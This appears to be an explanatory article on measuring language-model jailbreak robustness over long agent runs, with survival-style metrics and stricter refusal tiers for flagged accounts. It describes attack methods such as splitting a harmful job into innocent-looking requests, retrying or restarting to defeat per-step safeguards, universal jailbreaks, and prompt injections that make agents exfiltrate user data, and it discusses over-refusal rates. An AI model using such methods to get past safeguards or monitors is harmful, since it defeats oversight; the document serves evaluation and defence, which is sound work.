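# Testing jailbreak robustness over long agent runs, and refusing more for users flagged as high risk

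## Jailbreaks, long agent runs and flagged users

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse some requests, including those for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into someone else's network. The line between the requests a model helps with and those it refuses is its refusal boundary. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its developer has tried to prevent.

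Early jailbreak research focused on chatbots, and testers mostly judged a model by its final reply to a prompt. Testing is now more complicated because models carry out long tasks with little supervision, which gives attackers many more chances to jailbreak them, and because developers have begun to set different refusal thresholds for different users. In September 2026 OpenAI announced work on both jailbreak robustness over long tasks and user-specific refusals for a model called GPT-6 Astra.

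### A request split over several turns

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, describes the usual loop, in which the agent breaks the user's objective into subtasks, calls a tool, and uses the result to choose its next step. A trajectory is the full record of one run (user messages, model replies, tool calls and tool results), and a turn is one exchange in it. Anyone who reports a number of turns has to say whether tool calls count, since a coding agent may make fifty between two user messages.

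Gandalf, a password game that the security company Lakera has run online since May 2023, is a harmless example. A model has a password in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message, and players try to get the model to reveal it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million people have played. Suppose a player asks for the password outright and the model declines. The player then asks how many letters it has, what letter it starts with, and for a word that means roughly the same, and guesses. None of these later questions asks for the password itself, so a model that weighed each one separately might answer them all.

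The player also learns from failure. If the model refuses to answer the question about the first letter, the player can try a different approach in the next message. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes the next message in response to the last reply. Pfister and colleagues therefore count by session, in which an attacker keeps sending prompts until one works or the attacker gives up. The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers who never succeed. For sessions of a single prompt, this is one minus the attack success rate (ASR). ASR is the more common measure, and it is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful under a stated budget. A judge is the person or model that decides whether the tested response was harmful. Gandalf doesn't need a judge because the player must type in the password to advance, but most real tests have no such check.

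Checking only an agent's final reply can also miss unsafe behaviour. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks against two small open models and found that planning, memory and tool use could stay unsafe even when a defence had made the final reply safe. Results from models of that size are weak evidence of how often this happens in the largest systems. The final reply is still not enough to judge a larger agent by, because a refusal at the end does not undo a harmful command the agent has already run.

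### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection a third party puts hostile text in a web page, document or email that the agent reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent researching apartments for a user, where one listing contains hidden instructions to recommend it whatever the user's criteria. In a more harmful example, an email tricks an agent that is answering the user's overnight emails into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the potential damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

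People have long confused the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection"; Willison (2024), a software developer, complained about this in a blog post. The difference matters a good deal once accounts carry risk flags, which mark accounts whose behaviour suggests a raised chance of misuse. The account holder is the right person to look at after a jailbreak attempt but is the victim of an injection, so tightening the rules for that account after an injection would penalise the wrong person.

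Published results do not always separate jailbreaks from prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety documentation for the model, classifies a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection. Mia and colleagues classify attacks by what they achieve, regardless of route, so they count an injection as a jailbreak if it gets past an explicit safety policy. Two robustness scores with the same label may therefore measure resistance to different attackers.

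### The layers of a deployed system

Refusals are the first of several safeguards that developers combine so that the failure of one does limited damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for the generation before Astra, describes a typical set of safeguards.

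Refusals trained into the model are the first layer of safeguards. OpenAI runs its published jailbreak evaluations on the model alone, without the other production safeguards, so the scores measure only that layer and are weak evidence of how hard the finished product is to abuse.

Monitors, which come second, are separate classifiers or models that watch a deployed system's conversations and can block a reply or escalate the case. If a monitor gives each request or reply a risk score, the refusal threshold is the score above which it blocks. Some products use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. With GPT-5.6, ChatGPT users could choose to retry a prompt on a less capable model.

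The third layer is action against accounts. When an account's record in the monitoring system reaches a set level, OpenAI may send the account for deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The possible results, from mildest to most severe, are extra monitoring, stricter blocking or loss of the most sensitive capabilities, and suspension or a ban. A risk tier is a group of accounts with the same refusal boundary, monitoring and access.

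The last layer is vetted access, which makes the model refuse less, rather than more, for users who have proved who they are and what they need it for. OpenAI has one such trusted access programme for cybersecurity and another for biology. Monitoring continues in both, and the highest-risk kinds of help remain off limits.

### Why long runs and user risk belong together

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI based its case for its cyber safeguards on the claim that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns". OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the quality of the model's work drops and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. Its threat model for biology is similar, in that it worries less about one bad answer than about repeated, tailored troubleshooting, which frequent refusals and bans would disrupt.

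The chance of completing a job falls exponentially with the number of steps only if the attacker can't keep retrying failed steps. Suppose each step of a fifty-step job gets past the safeguards nine times in ten, independently of the others. If a single failure ends the run, the job succeeds with probability 0.9^50, or about one time in two hundred. If the attacker can rephrase and retry without limit or penalty, the job takes 50/0.9, or about 56, attempts on average, so the safeguards barely slow it. To prevent this, the system has to count failures and act on them by closing the session or restricting the account, which makes long-run robustness partly a matter of how the system uses account history.

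A universal jailbreak undermines the argument differently, because the same technique works on many different prohibited requests. The attacker develops it once and reuses it at every step, which is why OpenAI gives these jailbreaks priority. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had reported by launch, and some of them held up over long agent runs.

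Some steps toward harm need no jailbreak, because each looks innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models to win remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, which any model will give. The paper also describes a person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The press reported that this person had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and the legality of fireworks in Arizona, but reported no request for instructions to build a bomb.

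Brown and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot detect this kind of misuse prompt by prompt and has to keep a record of past queries and replies under a stable account. The record helps in the job-fraud case, where a dozen applications under a dozen names would stand out. It helps less in the Las Vegas case, because a recreational shooter might ask all three questions, and even a full history would be suspicious but inconclusive. One account's record can also miss part of the evidence, since the threat model in the Astra card has users combining permissible steps across sessions, products, tools and accounts.

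### What OpenAI announced in September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous abilities. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

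OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, makes both claims in one paragraph. It says Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, "including across longer trajectories", and cites offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing. It also says OpenAI has "additionally trained in the ability to adjust the model's refusal boundary" for "users flagged as potentially high risk", so as "to be more conservative" and "cover a broader range of dual use risks". Dual-use help, such as finding a flaw in a program, can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

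The wording differs between documents. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company applies "a more conservative model-behavior boundary" to "accounts assessed as higher risk", and that this boundary "refuses a broader range of potentially risky cyber assistance". This describes something OpenAI does and covers only cybersecurity, whereas the overview describes something the model is able to do. The system card repeats the sentence about accounts but also presents the adjusted boundary as a setting for deployments that call for more caution. OpenAI says the adjusted version "disallows most dual-use scenarios that are typically allowed". For biology, the card describes a similar boundary that the company can enable "in high-risk scenarios", but that sentence does not mention accounts.

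The evidence best supports the narrow conclusion that OpenAI applies stricter limits to cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and that these limits restrict a good deal of work other users may do freely. Neither announcement gives the number of flagged accounts or the evidence required for a flag.

*Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from a fixed set of prompts that do not adapt to the model's replies, so they do not support the claim about longer trajectories. The post connects the two halves of the announcement more directly than the overview does. In it, OpenAI says it has "expanded the context of our monitoring systems" for high-risk users, meaning that the monitors take in more material when an account is under suspicion.

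### What a stricter tier costs

Over-refusal means declining or blocking a request that the developer's own policy permits. Any safeguard can increase security by over-refusing. Pfister and colleagues write the developer's aim as a weighted sum, V = (1 − λ)Q + λR. Q measures security, such as the share of attackers who fail, and R measures usefulness, such as the share of legitimate sessions that finish without a block. λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness relative to security. A system that blocks everything scores perfectly on Q and zero on R.

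Pfister and colleagues found that closing the whole session at a limit of three flags stopped 75% of the attacks that every defence had missed when checking prompts one at a time, because the attackers had triggered the defences on earlier tries. It also disrupted legitimate sessions. They estimated this harm by randomly combining sixty prompts written to look suspicious into sessions as long as the attackers', so the estimate probably overstates the harm to ordinary users. It may be accurate for people whose legitimate work often involves requests that look suspicious.

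Astra's general safeguards show the same pattern at a larger scale. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, found that they refused 82.9% of the requests it had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, they also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from about 1%. These rates are from before any tightening for flagged users. A better model can refuse more harmful requests and fewer benign ones, and OpenAI reports that Astra did so in its broader safety tests. But for a given model and monitor, a stricter setting refuses more of both.

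Risk tiers are meant to limit the strict setting to accounts where attackers are more common. How well that works depends on the accuracy of the flag, and long runs make a false flag more likely. If a classifier wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless items as harmful (its false positive rate), a harmless run with two hundred independent checks has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. OpenAI warned users before the launch that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

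When real misuse is rare among accounts, even an accurate classifier can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Security researchers are especially likely to be flagged wrongly because they look for the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in a field where so much work is dual-use, and that it may catch valuable defensive work. It directs people doing that work to trusted access.

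## Designing a test that runs over many turns

A multi-turn jailbreak test simulates an attack. The tester picks a harmful goal, an attacker and a defender, which is the model or product under test. The tester also decides what the attacker can see, how much the defender remembers and the attacker's budget, which is the number of messages, retries or hours the attacker may use. The threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and has access to.

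Changing one of these rules can turn a near-perfect score into a mediocre one. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, with five battles for each pairing and scenario, or 945 in all. The attacking model wrote a message, read the defender's reply and tried again until it succeeded or reached 15 rounds. Counting only the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Counting all the rounds in the same transcripts, it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The success rate was still rising at round 15, a limit the researchers chose to save computing costs.

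The gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML machine learning conference gives a slightly different range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, which is another reason not to read much into a difference of one or two percentage points.

### The harmful goal

Each of the 21 scenarios gives the defender a job, a place where the attacker can insert text, and a win condition for the attacker that a program can check. In one, the defender audits vendors, and the attacker wins if a particular vendor scores at least 70. In another, the defender drafts replies to support tickets, and the attacker wins if a referral code appears in a draft. Eleven scenarios test indirect prompt injection and six test leaks of private data, so the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

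The mix of attack goals in a test can determine which model looks safer. Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with more battles. In one, Opus leaked a secret from its session in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In the other, the attacker forged a change to a paper's review scores, which Gemini accepted in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. Averaging the two scenarios would hide that Opus and Gemini are weak against different attacks.

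The tester also chooses how hard the goals are. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which probably widened the gap between round 1 and round 15. The gap would have been smaller if the goals had been nearly impossible, or so easy that most attackers succeeded at once. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that single-round scoring can miss failures, but it doesn't reliably show how many are missed in ordinary use.

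### The attacker

The simplest attack sends every defender the same fixed list of messages, but such lists transfer poorly between models. Jain and colleagues replayed the message sequences from 62 successful battles three times against each defender. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% against the other two models. A new model can therefore do well on old attacks because they were developed against a different model. Replay is still a good way to check whether a developer has fixed a known weakness.

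A live attacker model adapts, but it may refuse to write some attacks, in which case the test understates what a determined person could do. Anthropic avoids this in one of its tests by using a "helpful-only" attacker, a version of a model without safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the set-up.

Different attackers also find different weaknesses. Pooling all three attacking models gave Jain and colleagues 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, although some of that gain must come from running three times as many battles. Results also depend on the harness, the software that builds the model's prompts and keeps track of the attack, so naming the attacker model isn't enough to describe a test. In a competition on the same benchmark, every entrant used gpt-oss-20b and wrote their own harness. The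 attack success rate varied by 23 percentage points between attackers' harnesses and by 27 between defenders'.

### Turns, retries and restarts

A turn limit caps the length of one conversation, but on its own it doesn't cap the total number of messages an attacker can send. The attacker can retry, by sending a reworded version of a message that failed, or restart, by abandoning the conversation and beginning another. With ten turns per conversation and twenty conversations, an attacker can send two hundred messages.

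Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much an attack's budget affects its success rate. They tested five published attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They first ran each attack in its original configuration, with up to 50 messages, then limited every attack to ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, the success rate of Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%. This attack needs a large budget because it backtracks repeatedly when a conversation isn't working. The success rate of Crescendo, which gradually steers a harmless conversation toward the prohibited request, stayed at about 24%.

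A tester who wants to rank attacks should give each one the same budget. For deciding whether a model is safe to release, reporting the attack success rate at several budgets seems better than picking one, because real attackers choose their own budgets.

### What the attacker can see

Extra attempts can help an attacker through luck or through learning from earlier attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, fifteen attempts would succeed about 14% of the time, which is in the range that Jain and colleagues found. To separate luck from learning, they ran three scenarios with an attacker that could see its earlier messages and the defender's replies, then again with one that could not, giving both 15 attempts. The attacker with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and the attacker without it won none. The samples are small, but learning clearly mattered much more than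 luck in these scenarios.

Attackers in the benchmark also receive feedback from the scoring program, which no real user gets. Anthropic tells its automated attacker when a safeguard has blocked a request. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker read only the target's replies, though it can use its own judge to score them and plan the next message. More feedback makes the attacker stronger, which suits a test meant to find weaknesses before release. A test meant to estimate how much effort a jailbreak would take an ordinary account holder should show the attacker only what the product shows.

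### What the defender remembers

Each round of the 945 battles started a new session, and the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The test therefore measures how the defender handles repeated attempts by an attacker who learns, but not how a model's behavior changes over a long conversation, such as that of an agent a hundred steps into a task.

Jain and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, with Opus attacking all three defenders on three scenarios. ASR was 57.4% against defenders without memory and 31.5% against defenders that could see the earlier rounds. ASR fell again, to 14.8%, when the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing dialogue, which is a little surprising because tailored instructions should help the attacker. Each condition had 54 battles, so chance may account for part of the second drop.

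Memory probably helped these defenders because a series of failed attempts looks suspicious, but it can also help the attacker. As Zhang and colleagues describe, many multi-turn attacks use harmless early turns to set up a context in which a later request seems acceptable, and a defender that forgets those turns can't be steered this way. A low score for a memoryless defender is therefore no evidence about gradual steering.

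Some tests let the attacker rewind to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. This removes the failed attempt from the defending model's context but keeps the earlier turns that help the attacker. The ability is realistic because some chat products let users do much the same thing by editing an earlier message.

### What ends a run

Jain and colleagues end a battle at the first success or after round 15. Stopping at the first success is reasonable when the goal is a single secret or decision, but in a longer task it leaves unmeasured how much further the attacker could have got. Stopping at the first refusal is worse, because a multi-turn test is meant to measure what an attacker can achieve by persisting.

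An agent may also stop on its own before using up its budget. In an Anthropic test of hacking ability, run with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 had 300 turns per task. In half the runs, the software sent the model a message to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The average score was 12.6 out of 16 in those runs and 11.8 in the others. The difference is modest, but sending such a message takes an attacker almost no effort, so a jailbreak test of an agent should probably include one.

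### Taking an attack apart

MT-JailBench is mainly a tool for finding out why an attack works. Zhang and colleagues divide a multi-turn attack into five parts:

- the strategy, or overall plan for the conversation
- prompt generation, which writes the next message
- refinement, which rewrites a message that failed
- flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop
- the evaluation function, which is the judge

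The parts are interchangeable, so a tester can replace one and hold the others fixed.

Changing the judge had the largest effect on some attacks. Zhang and colleagues rescored the original runs and counted a success only when three different judges agreed. Against GPT-5, the attack called Foot-in-the-Door fell from 71.1% to 12.0%, while Crescendo fell only from 24.1% to 19.0%. Combining the strict scoring with the small budget changed the ranking, and Crescendo rose from last place to second:

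| Attack on GPT-5 | ASR with its own budget and judge | ASR with ten messages and three judges agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% |

Zhang and colleagues fixed the budget and judge, then started from Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks. Prompt generation made the most difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. The researchers think this may be why those two did best. Better refinement and flow control gave moderate gains. Inventing many strategies mattered less, since repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy, with some randomness in the wording, eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's pool of different ones.

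Combining Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control produced an attack that beat both of its sources on 19 of 21 models. A developer who tests only against published attacks in their published form is therefore likely to overestimate a model's robustness. The swaps all began from one attack, so they don't show how every combination would behave. The experiments also covered only text conversations without tools.

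### The bare model or the full system

OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 tests the model without its production safeguards. The attackers use multi-turn strategies from OpenAI's own red-teaming (trying to break a system to find its faults), and they probe, adapt and escalate during the conversation. A judge scores each reply by whether it gives meaningful help toward harm.

OpenAI reports the worst-case defender success rate and says that at a high attacker budget, both the model and the judge have to withstand every attack. This suggests that a scenario counts as defended only if every attack within the budget fails. That standard gets stricter as the budget grows. If a model has an independent 99% chance of resisting each of fifty attacks, it has only about a 60% chance of resisting them all. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, even a perfectly safe model has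 the same 60% chance of passing. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI expects more variance at high budgets and calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

In August, OpenAI updated the same card with results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red controls only one message in the final attack, and OpenAI reports the average success rate per attempt. These scores aren't comparable with those from the multi-turn evaluation, which uses a different budget and a different measure.

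Anthropic also leaves out the production safeguards in its conversational tests, in which a simulated user tries to steer the model gradually toward a harmful outcome. It reports results without a system prompt and with a near-final version of the one used on claude.ai, its chat site. The safety instructions in that prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added one paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. The added paragraph stopped the forged review scores from working at all but didn't change how often the secret leaked. Even a "bare model" result therefore depends on what the system prompt contained.

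For cyberattacks, Anthropic tests the model together with its safeguards. The helpful-only attacker can call the defender up to 400 times, learns when a safeguard blocks it, and can rewind. Each task has a concrete goal inside a sealed environment, such as encrypting a victim's files or copying data out, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 over eight runs per model. Anthropic had removed two tasks and added seven since its previous report, so it reran the older models on the new set to make the results comparable.

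A full-system test is closer to what a user experiences, but its results are harder to interpret. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable performed nearly identically to Opus 4.8. A harmful reply in such a test may therefore come from the older model, and a good score may be due entirely to the classifiers rather than the model's own refusals. A full-system test can also omit some safeguards. The 400-call test, as Anthropic describes it, doesn't include account restrictions, although a real user who triggered dozens of blocks would risk losing access.

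A developer needs to test both the bare model and the full system. Bare-model scores show whether training has improved refusals and how much protection remains if a monitor fails. Someone deciding whether a product is safe enough to release should give more weight to the full-system results, and should expect them to go out of date when the developer changes a classifier.

Labels for test conditions also need to be clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that evaluations "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise. The passage contrasts this with a helpful-only version of the model, so "safeguards" might mean refusal training, separate classifiers or both.

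### Attackers who split the job

Anthropic also hired outside testers, and one of the results shows how much a test's outcome depends on how success is defined. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws, and it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working attack, and in all four a less capable model supplied the critical final steps.

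Anthropic's policy allows each of those requests, and the company expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would test that expectation. A test confined to one conversation with one model would have missed all four attacks, so a tester has to decide beforehand whether the attacker may open new conversations and use other models. The tester also has to decide beforehand whether combining permitted pieces into something prohibited counts as a success.

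### Tests of malicious agent use

Anthropic has separate tests for agents, which cover malicious coding with its Claude Code tool, malicious use of a computer's ordinary programs, and influence campaigns. The coding tests also include legitimate security tasks, to check for over-refusal. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more often, which a test with only malicious requests would have missed.

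The influence-campaign test measures how capable a model is. Anthropic ran it on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, so a high score doesn't show whether the released model would refuse. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had become too easy.

This general plan seems to have carried over to the next version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again presents one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the new system card, again separates harmlessness from agentic safety and has a heading for influence campaigns.

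### What a report has to state

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They recorded attack results together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the attempt budget, and kept only a narrower claim when those details were missing. They also recommend fixing budgets in advance and keeping test versions fixed. For a long agent run, a comparable report needs somewhat more:

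- the model version, system prompt, tools, active monitors and any fallback model, and whether the system can restrict an account during the test
- the harmful goals, how the testers chose them, and whether the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections
- who or what the attacker is, including its harness and whether it can use other models
- the limits on turns, retries, restarts and total messages, and whether tool calls count as turns
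- what the attacker sees after each attempt
- what the defender remembers after a retry, restart or rewind
- what ends a run, who judges it, and whether ASR is per message, per run or per goal
- the number of runs for each goal, with the uncertainty
- how the same set-up performs on legitimate tasks

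## Scoring robustness over a whole trajectory

A model that rarely gives way on any single turn can still be likely to give way at some point in a long run. If an attacker gets 50 turns, each with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is measured per turn or per run.

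The share of replies that comply and the share of conversations with no failures can't be calculated from each other, because failures may cluster. OpenAI checks every reply in its simulated mental-health conversations for GPT-5.6, instead of only the last, and reports the share that comply with its policies. Suppose 100 such conversations have 20 replies each, and 20 of the 2,000 replies break the rules. Then 99% of replies comply. If all 20 bad replies come from one conversation, 99 of the 100 conversations have no failures, but if they come from 20 different conversations, only 80 do. A tester who wants to report both figures has to record which run each failure belongs to.

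A per-run ASR still doesn't measure how long the attack took. Attacks may succeed in half of all runs against each of two models, but usually on the first message against one and after forty messages against the other. A monitor that has to see several suspicious messages before it acts could protect the second model but not the first.

### Hazard, survival and turns to success

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare how long patients live after different treatments, and their methods carry over. Let T be the turn on which a jailbreak first succeeds. The hazard at turn t, written hₜ, is the chance that the attack succeeds on that turn, given that it failed on every earlier one. The survival curve S(t) is the chance that the model has held through turn t:

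S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

1 − S(t) is the ASR for a budget of t turns, so the curve gives the ASR at every budget up to the longest one tested. With a constant hazard of 2%, half of all attacks succeed by turn 35, and an attacker who never gives up needs 50 turns on average. Unlike the shortcut 0.98^50, the formula doesn't require the turns to be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on the earlier attempts having failed.

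Hazards are seldom constant. They rise if the attacker learns or if early turns set up context for later ones, and they may fall if a string of suspicious requests makes the model more likely to refuse. The measured hazard can also fall because a test mixes easy and hard goals. Suppose half the goals have a 10% hazard on every turn and the other half are impossible. The pooled hazard starts at 5% and drops to about 1% after 20 turns, because the attacker has already achieved most of the easy goals and the impossible ones remain. Plotting a separate curve for each type of goal avoids mistaking this drop for a rise in the model's refusals.

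Another mistake is to average the number of turns over successful attacks only. Suppose one model breaks in 2 runs out of 100, both times on turn 3, and another breaks in 90, after an average of 12 turns. By this measure, the first looks four times easier to break. Survival methods include the unsuccessful runs as "censored", meaning no jailbreak had occurred when observation stopped.

OpenAI publishes a worst-case defender success rate at a budget of n attacks. As a function of n, this rate is a survival curve S(n), with time counted in attacks, each of which can run over several turns.

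### Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) turn the survival curve into a single number in *Helpful to a Fault*. Their automated test, STING, has one model invent a harmless-looking persona and split a harmful goal into phases. An attacker model then works through the phases in conversation with the target agent, while two judges check each reply for refusals and completed phases. A jailbreak counts only when the agent has completed every phase. If a strategy fails within ten turns, the attacker tries another, up to ten strategies in all.

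"Time" in their analysis is the number of strategies tried, so it doesn't count turns. The discovery curve D(s) is the share of goals for which at least one of the first s strategies has succeeded, or one minus survival. Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD) is the sum of that curve up to the maximum number of strategies, N:

RMJD(N) = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(N)

It runs from 0, if no strategy ever works, to N, if the first always does. A higher value means that the model breaks sooner or more often. Here are two invented models with the same final ASR:

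| | D(1) | D(2) | D(3) | D(4) | D(5) = final ASR | RMJD(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 2.15 |
| Model B | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 1.20 |

An attacker who stops at the first success, or after five failures, would try 3.35 strategies on average against Model A and 4.30 against Model B. Model B's curve is still climbing at the fifth strategy while Model A's has levelled off, so Model B might well be the weaker of the two with a larger budget, which RMJD alone wouldn't show.

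Different curves can also have the same RMJD. A model that breaks at the first strategy on 20% of goals and never on the rest has an RMJD(5) of 1.0, and so does a model that breaks on 50% of goals, always at the fourth strategy. RMJD is useful alongside the final ASR and the plotted curve, and only for comparing tests with the same N.

Some runs end early because the software crashes or the money runs out. Talokar and colleagues estimate survival with the Kaplan–Meier method, which can use such runs up to the point where they stop. At each strategy k, the tester divides the number of first successes, dₖ, by the number of runs still going, nₖ, and subtracts the result from one. Survival is the product of these terms:

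S(s) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₛ/nₛ)

Suppose 10 of 100 runs succeed on the first strategy, 10 more crash before the second, and 8 of the remaining 80 succeed on the second. Survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the ASR after two strategies is 19%. Dividing the 18 successes by 100 runs would give 18%, but that wrongly counts the crashed runs as if the model had resisted the second strategy.

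When a monitor shuts down a run, the tester should count it as a successful defense for the full budget, unless the threat model lets the attacker return with a new account. Censoring the run, as one would after a crash, assumes that it would have gone on to break at the same rate as the others, but the safeguard stopped the attack.

Talokar and colleagues also use a Cox model, a standard way of comparing hazards between conditions. It gives each harmful goal its own baseline hazard and estimates a hazard ratio, the factor by which a condition multiplies that baseline. They used it to measure the effect of the attack's language. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that each new strategy was one and a half times as likely as at baseline to break a model that had resisted so far. The same method could compare a model's standard refusal boundary with the stricter one for flagged accounts, separating the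 effect of the boundary from the difficulty of the goals.

The budget can also be money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports costs under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it reports finding no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Because this observation is censored, $14,000 is only a lower bound on the attacker's cost.

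### When the attacker has to pass every check

The 64% calculation suits harms that need only one bad reply, such as a leaked password. For a harm that takes many steps, compounding can instead lower the attacker's chance of success. If a job has 100 steps and each gets past the safeguards 95% of the time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

OpenAI argues that an attacker's costs rise exponentially over the dozens to hundreds of turns in a cyberattack. That argument depends on this second calculation, which assumes that one failure ends the attack and that the steps are independent. If either assumption is wrong, the result changes drastically.

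If each step allows one retry with the same odds as the first attempt, a step fails only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 78%.

A universal jailbreak breaks the independence assumption, because a technique that works on one step will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, 95% of attackers have a technique that the safeguards never catch, and the safeguards block every step the other 5% try. The average pass rate per step is still 95%, but now 95% of jobs succeed. Even a precise per-step pass rate therefore can't show how often attackers finish a job, so testers have to run whole jobs.

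The steps of a job also differ in importance. An attacker may be able to do all but one of them alone or with a weaker model. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives priority to broadly reusable attacks, but it also tracks jailbreaks that work on a single task if they enable "a consequential step" toward severe harm. That seems right, since the exponential argument doesn't apply to a step that the attacker needs to pass only once.

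### Measuring the harmful work completed

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's robustness to jailbreaks over whole tasks. Automated searches for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU-hours, and OpenAI then applied the best jailbreak to CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. It defined attack success rate (ASR) as the share of tasks an attacker could solve by getting past all the safeguards over hundreds of tool calls.

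With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced performance. Some jailbreaks rely on elaborate disguises that make the model worse at the task, and a test that only checks whether the model refuses would not detect that loss.

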